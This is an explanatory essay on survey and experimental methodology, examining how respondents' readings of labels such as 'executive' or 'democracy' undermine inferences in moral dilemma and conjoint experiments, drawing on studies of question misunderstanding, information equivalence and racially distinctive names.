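# Ambiguous Attribute Labels and the Validity of Moral Dilemma Experiments

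## What does a moral dilemma experiment measure, and what do its labels have to do?

In a moral dilemma experiment, participants choose between outcomes that each harm someone, and researchers infer the participants' values from their choices. The form goes back to a philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Survey researchers have since turned such puzzles into questionnaires that thousands of people, and in one case millions, have answered. A questionnaire can't describe each person's life in full, so designers use labels, which are words, short phrases or icons such as "executive", "large man" or "nine years on the waiting list". The feature a label stands for, such as status, fitness or time waited, is an attribute.

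*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked website visitors to choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Its analysis of social status compared executives with homeless people and found a clear preference for sparing executives, though a weaker one than the preference for sparing the young. The designers chose the label "executive" to convey high status, which is its intended reading. A respondent who spares the executive may read the label that way, or she may picture someone with a family to support and a few hundred employees. The analyst pools her choice with everyone else's and infers that people would rather spare those of higher status. The data record the label and the choice but not what she pictured, so this inference depends on a guess about how respondents read the label.

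There is some reason to doubt this for social status in particular. In their reply to Bigman and Gray's (2020) critique, *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine researchers reported results from 585,531 users who, after making their choices, used sliders to indicate how much each attribute should count. The slider answers clearly differed from the choices only for social status. Users had spared high-status characters more often, but they favoured equal treatment on the slider. The researchers interpreted this as an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on. However, the same difference would be expected if some users had spared the executive for a reason other than status, and we cannot distinguish these explanations using the two sets of answers.

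### From choices to a number

In a vignette experiment, respondents judge short descriptions whose details the researcher varies at random. A conjoint experiment is a vignette experiment in which several attributes vary at once. Respondents usually choose between two profiles, each a complete set of attribute values. Marketing researchers introduced conjoint analysis in the early 1970s to measure what consumers want, and sociologists developed their vignettes separately in the same decade.

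Stantcheva's online appendix to *How to Run Surveys* presents the same task as a vignette and as a conjoint table. Respondents decide whether foreign residents should receive Swiss citizenship. The vignette is a short paragraph about a 30-year-old man from Turkey who has lived in Switzerland since birth, has completed an apprenticeship, speaks good German with an accent and "is assimilated in Switzerland". The conjoint table describes an applicant in seven rows, from sex and country of origin down to "integration status", where the entry might be "hardly different from a Swiss". Although the layouts differ considerably, respondents must interpret such phrases in both. "Assimilated", for example, could mean law-abiding, well liked by the neighbours or just inconspicuous.

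Conjoint experiments are useful because they separate attributes that usually occur together. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto 2014) discusses an earlier experiment that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Respondents reacted to the change, but researchers could not tell which of the three mattered, or whether respondents were reacting to what they inferred about the man's schooling or religion. Hainmueller and colleagues instead varied nine attributes of would-be immigrants independently and had each respondent judge five pairs.

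To summarise such choices, they proposed the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile (or, in a dilemma, spare it) when one attribute changes. In their example, a rich political candidate runs against an opponent. Making the candidate poor, while keeping everything else about both of them fixed, changes the candidate's probability of winning. The AMCE averages this change over all combinations of the other attributes, weighting each combination by how often it occurs. No single respondent faces all these contests, but because the attributes are randomly assigned, the average across respondents gives an unbiased estimate.

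In a version of the dilemma with invented numbers, respondents see 100 pairs, each with a group of young people and an equally large group of old people. Each group has one person in half the pairs and five in the other half.

| Size of each group | Pairs | Young spared | Old spared | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 |
| Five people | 50 | 41 | 9 | 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 |
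| All pairs | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 |

The AMCE of youth is 0.50, which is also the mean of 0.36 and 0.64. The Moral Machine's actual figure for age was 0.49.

It is easy to read too much into a figure of 0.50, because it depends on which groups face each other. In the table the young always face the old. If the designers added 50 pairs with young people on both sides and 50 with old people on both sides, half of the groups in those pairs would survive whatever anyone thought about age. The young would then survive in 125 of 200 appearances and the old in 75 of 200, and the AMCE would fall to 0.25 even though nobody's values had changed. Awad and colleagues expected a similar halving for five of their attributes if they gave same-type pairs equal weight.

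The AMCE combines how many people lean each way on an attribute with how strongly they lean, so a positive AMCE does not mean that a majority prefers the attribute. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* with handedness. Most voters are right-handed and might well prefer a right-handed candidate, other things being equal, but they care so little that the AMCE would be close to zero. In the usual conjoint design, where the opponent is also random, the AMCE of being a woman compares how a woman and an otherwise identical man would each do against the same mixed field of opponents. The paper warns against the common mistake of reading it as the chance that a woman beats a man.

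This calculation doesn't take into account what respondents thought "young" or "executive" meant. Hainmueller and colleagues count it as a strength that their estimate holds however respondents arrive at their choices, and it is a strength when the goal is to estimate the effect of a label. It becomes a problem when the analyst says what the estimate measures, because that depends on how respondents understood the label.

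### Naming what the number measures

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl put the investigator's question as "What constructs account for variance in test performance?" They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweating. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat when they fail. The correlation fits both interpretations, so the tester needs other evidence, such as whether the scores also track an established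 anxiety scale and whether they are unrelated to the students' career aims.

Like the sweating palms, the 0.50 in the invented table needs no further justification as a record of what respondents did when they saw certain labels. But "People value young lives more than old ones" is an interpretation of that record, and there are others. Respondents might think the young have more years to lose, or suppose that children are less to blame for being in the road. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that without assumptions about construct validity, a researcher cannot accurately label the cause or the outcome in an experiment.

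Random assignment rules out one kind of rival explanation, but not all of them. If chance alone decided which respondents saw "executive" and which saw "homeless person", the two groups differ on average in nothing else, so the label must have caused any difference in their choices. Hainmueller and colleagues cite an especially clean case, a survey that asked whether the United States should admit more "low-skilled" or "high-skilled" immigrants. The two versions differed only in that word, so it must have caused the effect.

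This does not show that skill caused the effect, for reasons explained in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018). Randomising a label guarantees that the label caused the difference in choices. It may have done so by changing the belief the designers meant to change or by changing respondents' beliefs about the background, and the choices look the same either way. In the paper's main example, respondents are asked whether they support attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Half read that the country is "a democracy" and half that it is not. The label changes beliefs about the country's form of government, but also about its location, and respondents may be less willing to attack a country they think is in Europe. The analyst can credit the whole effect to the intended belief only if the label leaves background beliefs unchanged, a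 condition that Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence. In their review of scenario-based survey experiments in political science, 14% showed some awareness of the problem.

### Four departures from the intended reading

Between the label and the inferred value, things can go wrong in four ways.

- The respondent takes the word in another sense: the designers mean "large man" as unfit, and she sees someone tall and strong.
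- The respondent draws an added inference, a belief about a feature nobody mentioned: she spares the executive because she assumes he has children.
- The respondent does not believe a stipulation, a fact the scenario tells her to accept: she reads that five people will certainly die and reckons that one or two will jump clear.
- The respondent understands the label as intended, but it matters to her for a reason the designers did not have in mind: she spares a child because he has had so little of his life yet, and the designers report that she wants to save as many years as possible.

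All of these problems are familiar from ordinary survey work. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, warns that respondents may interpret some terms in different ways. Hainmueller and colleagues caution that if a profile gives an immigrant's skills but omits his origin, respondents may infer the origin from the skills. As for disbelief, Stantcheva cites a 2014 study of a German household survey in which many respondents found some of the people described in a question about fair pay unrealistic.

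It is harder to notice when respondents understand a label but react to it for an unexpected reason. In the immigration experiment, immigrants with "no plans to look for work" suffered a larger penalty than those with any other single attribute value. The phrase is hardly ambiguous, but respondents might have penalized it because they disapproved of idleness or because they worried about the cost of supporting someone without a wage. Hainmueller and colleagues looked for signs of the worry about cost. If respondents had this worry, a profession that makes hardship unlikely should help most when the immigrant does not intend to work. Doctors had an advantage of 0.22 over janitors among immigrants with no plans to look for work. Among those who already had a contract with an employer, the advantage was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the worry about cost, but only loosely,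 because each estimate has a standard error of 0.06 and, if the two are independent, the difference between them falls a little short of conventional significance.

In a case like this, the respondent reads the wording correctly, but the analyst takes a choice made for one reason as evidence of another. Better wording will not help, because the wording was already clear.

It can be hard to tell whether a respondent is reacting to the label itself or to something she has inferred from it. One way to find out is to ask what would happen if the scenario supplied the missing fact. If a respondent who spared an executive changes her mind when told that he has no children, she had been relying on an added inference. If she still spares him, say because she thinks success deserves a reward, her reason concerns status itself, whether or not the designers expected that reason. The attribute's consequences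 complicate this distinction, because Dafoe and colleagues count as background only what the attribute does not itself bring about. By that standard, a respondent who assumes that an executive is well paid has added almost nothing to the label, since the job brings the pay, but one who assumes that he was born in the country has added an assumption about his background.

### The word or the attribute

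How much this matters depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the effect of a word as people ordinarily take it or the weight of the attribute behind the word. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the first aim by asking whether support for American anti-poverty programmes changes when a survey calls them "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor". The associations that "welfare" brings to mind are part of the effect, because they will come to mind again when a politician uses the word. Hainmueller and colleagues did something similar in an experiment on presidential candidates, entering "White" and "Caucasian" as separate values to see whether the two terms drew different responses. Any difference would be an effect of wording, which is a legitimate finding for a study with this aim.

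Under the first aim, the inferences people add to a label are part of what the experiment is meant to measure. A newspaper that wants to know how its readers will react to the headline "Driverless car kills homeless man" can run the experiment and take the result at face value for those readers and that wording. Ambiguity still limits how well the result generalizes, since readers elsewhere, or readers shown an icon instead of the phrase, may make different inferences.

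The second aim lacks this protection. A researcher who wants to know whether people give more weight to the lives of the well-off needs respondents who differ in their beliefs about status and in nothing else that affects the choice. When the label also changes their beliefs about children, health or blame, the measured effect need not bear any particular relation to the effect of status, as Dafoe and colleagues show. It can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

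Most moral dilemma experiments pursue the second aim, or at least researchers report them as if they did. Awad and colleagues, for example, wanted to tell policymakers which principles the public would accept in self-driving cars. A regulator deciding whether a car may take social status into account needs to know whether people care about status, not what they associate with an icon.

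## How often do people understand ordinary survey words differently from the authors?

Nobody has measured how often people misread labels across moral dilemmas in general. The best evidence on misreading comes from government surveys about everyday matters such as jobs, rooms and purchases. The agencies that run these surveys define words like "job" and "furniture", so researchers can check whether a respondent's answer fits the definition.

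*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes two questions about television viewing that almost everybody misinterpreted when Belson and Speak tested them in the 1960s. One was "What proportion of your evening viewing time do you spend watching news programmes?" Very few respondents knew what "proportion" meant, and only one of the 246 knew how to work it out. The other asked whether they usually watched the advertisements between two programmes on a weekday evening, and respondents often took "weekday" to mean any day of the week, or any day except Sunday. Kalton and Schuman chose these questions as illustrations of how badly a simple question can fail, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

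Printing the definition next to the question does not always help. When Gray and Gee checked the quality of the 1966 Sample Census of England and Wales, they found that one householder in six had reported the wrong number of rooms, even though the census defined a room in detail. Gray and Gee thought householders ignored the definition because they already knew how many rooms they had by their own way of counting.

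### Questions with a known right answer

To tell whether an answer is right, a researcher has to know the facts behind it, and in most surveys only the respondent knows them. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, solved this problem by giving 109 paid respondents receipts, floor plans and work descriptions belonging to fictional people. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau, who could not see these documents, then telephoned the respondents and asked twelve questions from real government surveys. The official definitions determined the correct answers.

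Half of each respondent's cases were straightforward. For example, the interviewer might ask whether Kelly had bought any household furniture when the receipt was for an end table. In the other half, which the researchers call complicated mappings, it was unclear whether the word covered the case. If the receipt was for a floor lamp, the correct answer was no, because the official definition of furniture excludes lamps. Another question asked whether Pat had more than one job. In the complicated version, Pat babysat for different families on different days, which the definition counts as one job because babysitters commonly work for several employers.

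Some interviewers had to read out the question and leave its meaning to the respondent, which is the strict form of standard survey practice. Others could explain the official definition, with varying degrees of freedom. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) reports that respondents answered 28% of the complicated cases correctly when the interviewer could explain nothing, and 87% when the interviewer could explain in her own words whenever she thought it necessary. Three more restricted ways of explaining gave between 55% and 66%. In the straightforward cases, answers were almost always correct with every method.

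A figure as low as 28% is hard to explain by confusion alone, because many of the questions were yes-or-no and random guessing would have got about half of those right. It seems more likely that most people understood the words in much the same way, but differently from the official definitions. For example, many people would call a floor lamp furniture, and that is correct English. The experiment measures how far respondents depart from the official definitions, even when those definitions are unusual.

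In a second experiment, Schober and colleagues tested whether real interviewers are more helpful than the strict rules allow. They asked eleven interviewers to work exactly as they ordinarily did, with 21 new respondents. Accuracy was 98% in the straightforward cases and 36% in the complicated ones. Most interviewers occasionally departed from the rules, and when they did so in a complicated case, accuracy rose to 79%. But they did this too seldom to raise the average much.

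The questions in these experiments were written with care. All twelve had been pretested, some extensively, and Schober and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a simpler wording than "Last week, did you do any work for pay?" Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *Respondents' Understanding of Survey Questions*, note that respondents can misinterpret even well-formulated questions, and that national surveys often pretest their questions for this reason.

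### Misreading in real surveys

We can learn little from the laboratory figures about how often people misread questions in practice, because the researchers chose to make half the cases complicated. Estimating how often such cases come up requires asking people about their own lives. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying question meaning in a household telephone survey*, interviewed 227 people from a national sample in the United States. The interviewers asked ten questions about housing and purchases, such as whether the respondent had paid any moving expenses in the past year, without explaining what the questions meant. A week later, different interviewers asked the same people the same questions. In half of these second interviews, respondents could ask what a question meant, and interviewers could volunteer an explanation.

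Respondents changed 22% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain the survey's words, and 11% when she could not. The 11-percentage-point difference is the best indication of how many answers had rested on a misreading that an explanation could correct. Respondents who had said yes to a purchase question also listed what they had bought, and these lists fitted the official definitions much better after an explanation. The explanations therefore seem to have brought people closer to the intended meaning rather than simply unsettling them. The researchers estimate that respondents' own circumstances resembled the complicated laboratory cases about 11% of the time, though this varied by concept.

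The comparison group is essential because people change their answers for many reasons. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Libby Jenke and Gary King collected evidence from 59 surveys and found that about 23% of respondents answer differently when asked the identical question twice in the same survey. Better wording hardly reduced this rate. Without a comparison group, the 22% in the telephone survey would have looked like a rate of misreading, but half of it was ordinary instability in people's answers.

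*When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad, 2018) examined 131 interviews about tobacco use. The researchers asked respondents how they had interpreted expressions such as "smoking" and "every day", then gave them the questionnaire again with standard definitions. The interpretations varied widely. When asked whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their entire life, 12% gave a different answer once they had the definition. Someone who used to take a few puffs of friends' cigarettes at parties, for example, might be unsure whether those count.

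Many of the misreadings in these interviews did not change the answer. Someone who has smoked a packet a day for twenty years will say yes to the 100-cigarette question however they define smoking, and someone who has never tried a cigarette will say no. The definition only affects the answers of people near the borderline. So far more respondents can understand a word differently from the authors than give a different answer because of it.

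*Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification* (Spiegelman and Conrad, 2025) reports similar results from a web experiment in which 1,014 people answered questions that called for numbers, such as how many hours of television they had watched in the past week. The survey's definition of "television" excluded films and anything streamed or recorded. Answers fitted the intended meaning worst among people who saw no definition. But on average, their answers differed by only about 0.19 standard deviations from those of the group with the most effective definitions, which were both written and spoken. This gap probably understates the effect of misreading, since many people in that group skipped the definitions.

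### Why the rates differ so much

The figures in the table are all in some sense rates of misreading, and they run from 2% to 72%.

| What people were answering | Rate | What it is a rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Household questions, complicated cases, no explanation allowed | 72% | Answers that did not fit the official definition |
| The same questions and cases, ordinary interviewing | 64% | Answers that did not fit the official definition |
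| The same questions, straightforward cases, ordinary interviewing | 2% | Answers that did not fit the official definition |
| Number of rooms in the 1966 census | 17% | Householders who reported a wrong number |
| Having smoked 100 cigarettes | 12% | Respondents who changed their answer when given a definition |
| Housing and purchases, national telephone sample | 11 points | Additional answers that changed when interviewers could explain |

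Most of the spread comes from differences in how many cases are complicated. Suppose people get 2% of straightforward cases and 64% of complicated ones wrong, as they did with ordinary interviewing. If half the cases are complicated, the overall error rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 64% = 33%. If 11% are complicated, as in the telephone survey, it is 0.89 × 2% + 0.11 × 64%, or about 9%, even though people understand the words equally well. The second result is close to the 11 points that the telephone survey found by a different method, but the comparison is rough because real complicated cases may not be as hard to classify as floor lamps.

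In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, researchers had people think aloud while they filled in questionnaires about their habits. One item was about whether they did a behaviour "without having to consciously remember". It was meant to measure whether they started the behaviour without being aware of it, but some thought it was about whether they could recall the behaviour afterwards. Departures from the intended meaning made up 42.7% of the problems the researchers recorded. That total leaves out answers that caused no problem, so 42.7% is not the rate at which people misread the items.

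Finally, rates depend on who is answering, and they can be high among people the questions were not written for. In *Assessing subclinical psychopathological and personality traits in a small-scale subsistence society* (2025), an interviewer put standard personality items to 22 Tsimane' people, translating from Spanish as he went. Participants did not understand the question in 25% of cases. In another 37%, they understood it but chose a point on the answer scale that did not match what they meant. This is an unusual case, because the researchers deliberately used unadapted items to show why such items need adapting, but it is still a reason for caution about any experiment that shows the same few words or icons to people all over the world.

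### Why respondents seldom notice

Respondents usually don't know when they have misread a question, so they don't think to ask about it or leave it blank. Conrad and Schober explain that a respondent has been personally invited to answer a survey written in ordinary words, so she can reasonably assume that the researchers chose words she would understand and that they mean the same thing by "bedroom" as she does. She also loses nothing if she is wrong, because an inaccurate answer is the researchers' problem.

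People are more careful about what a word means when a mistake would matter to them. In one experiment, participants looked at a floor plan on which a den served as a bedroom. Some had to say how many bedrooms the house had, as in a survey. Others had to look up the rent in a table that listed prices by number of bedrooms, and they asked for a definition about twice as often.

Even a respondent who notices a problem with a question may get no help with it. Conrad and Schober quote a telephone interview in which the interviewer asked whether the respondent had done any work for pay in the past week. The respondent explained that school was out but they were still drawing a salary. The interviewer replied "it's your call" and took the answer as a yes, although it should have been a no by the survey's own definition. The interviewer had followed her training, and an analyst could not have told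 from the recorded answer that there had been any doubt.

### From furniture to moral scenarios

Respondents in a moral dilemma experiment are in much the same position as survey respondents. The words are familiar, they have no reason to think that "executive" has a special meaning, misreading it has no consequences for them, and on a website there is nobody to ask. We should expect them to rely on their own understanding of the words, mostly without noticing. However, the percentages found in surveys may not apply to these experiments.

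The laboratory figures depend on official definitions, but there is no official answer to whom a car should spare. Kalton and Schuman write that factual questions have true values that a researcher could in principle find from another source, while opinion questions do not. Schober and colleagues say they do not know how far their findings apply to attitudes. They warn that explaining a word such as "abortion" in an opinion question could bias the answers, but add that if people interpret the word very differently, the question may not measure what it is supposed to.

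A moral dilemma has no correct choice, but its description can have an intended reading, and researchers can test whether respondents understood it. If the designers write down that "large man" means an unfit man, a researcher can check how many respondents took it that way without judging whether he should live. If the designers never decided what they meant, a researcher can show that respondents read the label differently from each other, but not which of them misread it.

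A second difference is where the ambiguity arises. In a household survey, people decide whether a word fits their own lives, which they know in detail. Most have no difficulty because they have bought nothing as hard to classify as a floor lamp. In a dilemma, they are given a word such as "executive" and have to imagine the person's age, family and character. Those details are missing for every respondent, so the 11% from the telephone survey can't be used to estimate how often readings of "executive" diverge. The true figure could be far higher. But many respondents may react to the word alone, or they may imagine different executives and spare all of them, in which case the differences would matter as little as the definition of smoking does to a heavy smoker.

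There is some direct evidence that people also misread questions without official answers. One of the most common questions in American political science asks people whether they think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. It is meant to measure identity, a sense of belonging to a party. In *Automated Cognitive Debriefing*, Hinck, Ilavarasan and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot ask 211 people what they thought the question meant. Many described it as a question about their beliefs, and others as one about how they vote or register. The researchers counted remarks rather than people, so the results don't show what share of people misread the question. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to several of the most common survey questions in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?* and report "large disconnects"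 between what researchers intended and what respondents understood.

The closest case to a moral dilemma concerns the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that people are only obliged to do what they are able to do. An influential experiment appeared to show that ordinary people reject it. According to Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, the philosopher Kyle Thompson then asked participants to explain their answers and found that about 90% accepted the principle but had interpreted the questions differently from the original researchers. For example, suppose a man has promised to meet a friend but is stuck in a broken lift. A respondent who agrees that he "ought" to be there may only mean that he has let his friend down. The 90% figure covers only one principle and relies on participants' explanations, which they may have made neater than their original reasoning. But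 if the figure is even roughly right, the original researchers attributed to most people a moral view that they did not hold.

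## What else do people infer from a label?

A respondent can understand a label as its designers intended and still infer features that the designers never mentioned. Respondents' choices don't reveal these inferences, so researchers have to ask about them. Dafoe and colleagues asked what respondents inferred from the word "democracy" in a scenario about a country developing nuclear weapons, and they also tested ways to prevent those inferences. Others have studied inferences from first names, which experimenters often use to suggest that someone is black or white.

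### How one word changes several beliefs

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the label (Z), the respondent's belief about the attribute (D), her background beliefs (B) and her answer (Y). Here Z is 1 if she reads that the country is a democracy and 0 if she reads that it is not. D is how democratic she takes the country to be, B includes her beliefs about its continent and religion, and Y is whether she supports attacking it. Information equivalence requires that, for every respondent i,

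B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0).

The condition holds if each respondent would have the same background beliefs whichever version she read. Researchers can't check this for one person, because nobody can read both versions for the first time. But because researchers assign the versions at random, the two groups should give the same average answers about continent or religion if the condition holds. If the averages differ, the condition has failed. Equal averages are weaker evidence that it holds, because opposite shifts in respondents' beliefs could cancel out.

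There is good reason to expect it to fail. Suppose a respondent thinks there are 60 democracies in the world, 30 of them in Europe, and 40 other countries, two of them in Europe (the numbers are invented). She should then put the chance that the country is European at 30 in 60, or 50%, if she reads "a democracy", and at 2 in 40, or 5%, if she reads "not a democracy". The scenario doesn't mention geography, but she would be unreasonable not to draw the inference.

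Dafoe and colleagues call a respondent a realistic Bayesian if she knows roughly which features go together in the world and uses each new fact to update her beliefs about the others. If respondents behave this way, a label will shift their beliefs about whatever goes with the attribute in real life, and researchers can use ordinary statistics to predict which ones. People who rely on stereotypes would make different inferences, but information equivalence would fail for them too.

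### Asking about what the scenario left out

In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues recruited 3,080 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the simplest version of the experiment, half read that the country "shows every sign that it will remain a democracy" and half read that it was not a democracy and showed no sign of becoming one. All then answered ten placebo questions, which ask about features the label should not affect. The questions covered the country's region, wealth, religion, race, oil reserves and military spending, and its links with the United States through alliance, trade, investment and joint military exercises.

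A country's government can affect its wealth or trade, so a respondent who takes such effects into account has not made a mistake. To limit this problem, the researchers asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. For wealth, respondents chose from ranges of income per head, which ran from under $500 to over $40,000. For religion, they judged how likely it was that most of the population had been Christian.

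The label shifted the average answer to all ten questions. People who read "a democracy" thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and white, less likely to have large oil reserves, and closer to the United States in trade and defence. Answers about military spending shifted least. The researchers had predicted this because democracies and other countries do not clearly differ in how much they spend on their militaries.

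The researchers plotted the sizes of these shifts without listing them, but they did report figures for how people understood the label itself. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2015), an earlier version of the study, converted respondents' judgements of the country's government to a standard democracy scale from −10 to 10. Taken literally, the democratic version describes a country that scores at least 6, but respondents put it at 3.3 on average. The two versions should have been 8 to 11 points apart, depending on how one reads "not a democracy", but respondents rated them only 5.5 points apart.

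Dafoe and colleagues attribute the low score to the rest of the scenario. The country is building nuclear weapons and has refused every request to stop, and few established democracies fit that description. When asked which real countries came to mind, respondents named places such as Iran, North Korea, Iraq and Pakistan. So people can infer background details from a label, and they can also interpret the label differently depending on the background.

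The placebo questions could create the beliefs they are meant to detect, since a respondent may not have thought about the country's religion until someone asked. In a pilot study, the researchers asked some people the placebo questions before the question about attacking and others after it, and found no sign that the order affected support for an attack. This is reassuring, but it could mean either that respondents had the background beliefs in mind all along or that the beliefs didn't affect their decision even after the questions brought them to mind.

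### Attempts to prevent the inferences

Designers of dilemmas often tell respondents to treat a case as purely hypothetical. Dafoe and colleagues tested such an instruction, which said that the situation was general and did not concern any country in the news. It made no noticeable difference, as one would expect if people rely on their knowledge of countries in general rather than of one particular country.

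A more common approach is to supply the missing facts. Some respondents read additional details about the country's military strength, its trade with the United States and whether the two were allies. Others read a scenario that the researchers call an embedded natural experiment. In it, the country had been a fragile democracy with a popular president, and experts thought the army would take over if the president died. Then an officer shot the president. Half of these respondents read that the bullet hit the president in the head and the army seized power, and the other half that it hit the president in the shoulder and the democracy survived. A country where the president survives such a shot is no more likely to be European or rich than one where the president dies, so respondents should not infer anything about the country's background from its present government.

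| Belief about the country | Label alone | Label with added details | Assassination story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, religion, race | Large shift | Large shift | Much smaller shift |
| Wealth, oil reserves | Large shift | Large shift | No detectable shift |
| Alliance and trade with the US | Shift | Smaller shift | No detectable shift |
| Joint exercises with the US, investment in the US | Shift | Smaller shift | No detectable shift |
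| Military spending | Slight shift | No detectable shift | No detectable shift |

The added details reduced the shifts in the beliefs they addressed, and in the closely related beliefs about joint exercises and investment, but rarely eliminated them. They did not reduce the shifts in other beliefs. The assassination story produced smaller shifts than the added details did, even in beliefs about alliance and trade, which the details had covered explicitly. It also changed people's beliefs about the country's government nearly as much as the simpler versions did, so the smaller shifts were not merely due to the story being too weak to affect anyone.

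In all three versions, respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger with the assassination story. If beliefs about wealth or religion had produced most of the effect, it should have shrunk when those beliefs stopped shifting. Information equivalence therefore failed badly in this experiment, but the failure did not mislead anyone about the direction of the effect. It may do so in other experiments, and researchers could not have ruled it out here without running the better version.

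### Where the remedies run into trouble

A few details help a little, but adding many more tires respondents and makes the person or country described harder to believe in. Dafoe and colleagues note that no Western European democracy applies Sharia law in criminal trials, so respondents asked to imagine one have nothing to base their answers on. Naming a real country supplies many details at once, but when some of the same researchers named Iran in another experiment, respondents still adjusted their beliefs about other features of the country.

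Adding a detail can even make an inference stronger. Dafoe and colleagues consider a researcher who sets the scenario in the Middle East so that respondents will stop guessing the region. The correlation between being a democracy and being an Islamic country is −0.47 worldwide but −0.67 within the Middle East. Respondents who know this will infer more about religion from the word "democracy" than if the researcher had not mentioned the region.

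Embedded natural experiments avoid this problem, but they are hard to write. Dafoe and colleagues rejected almost all of their ideas because the event did not seem random enough, was too complicated or too colourful, or would not have changed the country's government by much. They could not think of a believable accident that would turn a country like Belgium into a dictatorship. The result from the assassination story therefore applies to fragile states and may not hold for stable ones. Respondents who read the simpler versions also pictured a country in the Middle East or North Africa far more readily than one in Western Europe, so those versions have much the same limitation, though it is less obvious.

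People may also draw inferences from the accident itself. They may sympathise with a president who has just survived a shooting, and that alone could make them reluctant to attack. To test this, the researchers wrote a mirror-image story in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy. If sympathy for the survivor explained the original result, people should have been more reluctant to attack the dictatorship in this version. They were again more reluctant to attack the democracy, by a similar or slightly larger margin.

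Even a lottery can fail to convince people that an outcome is random. In an experiment on careers that Dafoe and colleagues ran with Audrey Latura, some respondents read that their employer did or did not subsidise childcare. Those who read that it did also expected other benefits and a more family-friendly workplace. In another version, the employer allocated free nursery places by random lottery, and respondents learned whether they had won one. The result should not have affected their view of the employer, but winners still thought somewhat better of it than losers did. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that because the scenario didn't give the odds, winners may have assumed there were many places, while losers may have assumed the lottery was a publicity stunt.

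### What a name conveys

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in research on racial discrimination. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers or landlords applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count the replies. In the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. Attributing the gap to race assumes that employers recognised the intended race and that nothing else they inferred from the names affected their decisions.

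Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 such audits, fewer than one in five of which had examined data on how people perceive the names. He asked 7,881 people to write down the race or ethnicity they associated with a series of names, most of which he had classified as black or white using New York birth records. The table shows how often their answers matched the intended race.

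| Surname | Black first names | White first names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Typical of the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| Typical of the other group (black or white) | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Typically Hispanic | not tested | 17.8% |

The averages hide large differences between names. With a surname such as Washington or Jefferson, more than 95% of people took DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal to be black, but fewer than 65% did so for Bria, Sade and Jasmine. Black respondents matched the intended race more often than others did, for 79.6% of black names, compared with 75.1% for white respondents and 67.7% for Asian respondents. A mismatch does not mean that the respondent was wrong. Only a third of the Jasmines in the New York records have black mothers, so a respondent who does not take Jasmine to be black has probably made a good guess, even if a researcher used the name to signal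 a black applicant.

People recognised black names as black much more often when less educated mothers tended to choose them. DaQuan and Jabari are almost equally distinctive, since about 92% of the boys with each name have black mothers. But 57% of the mothers who chose Jabari had been to college, compared with 13% of those who chose DaQuan. Among all black names, recognition was 91.8% for the quarter with the least educated mothers and 59.5% for the quarter with the most educated. Researchers who choose the names that readers recognise most reliably will therefore tend to choose names that also suggest a lower social class.

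People also infer social class from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports about 152,000 judgements of 1,000 full names, collected from 11,530 people. On average, respondents thought that people with black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. Names may also suggest other traits. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database of people's ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, so researchers can check a name's other associations before using it.

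Stating the missing fact helps about as much here as it did in the nuclear scenario. Crabtree and colleagues told one group of respondents that the named person had either a high-school diploma, a degree from a public university or a degree from a private Ivy League university. People still placed black names in a lower social class than white names with the same qualification. The gap was much smaller, but still present, for Ivy League graduates.

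Dafoe and colleagues found something similar when they repeated part of a 2013 experiment by Christopher DeSante, in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. DeSante included a rating of each applicant's quality as a worker, hoping to separate racial hostility from concerns about work ethic. The rating stopped people from inferring differences in the applicants' work history and criminal record, but they still thought Latoya was more likely than Emily to have grown up poor and to have another child soon.

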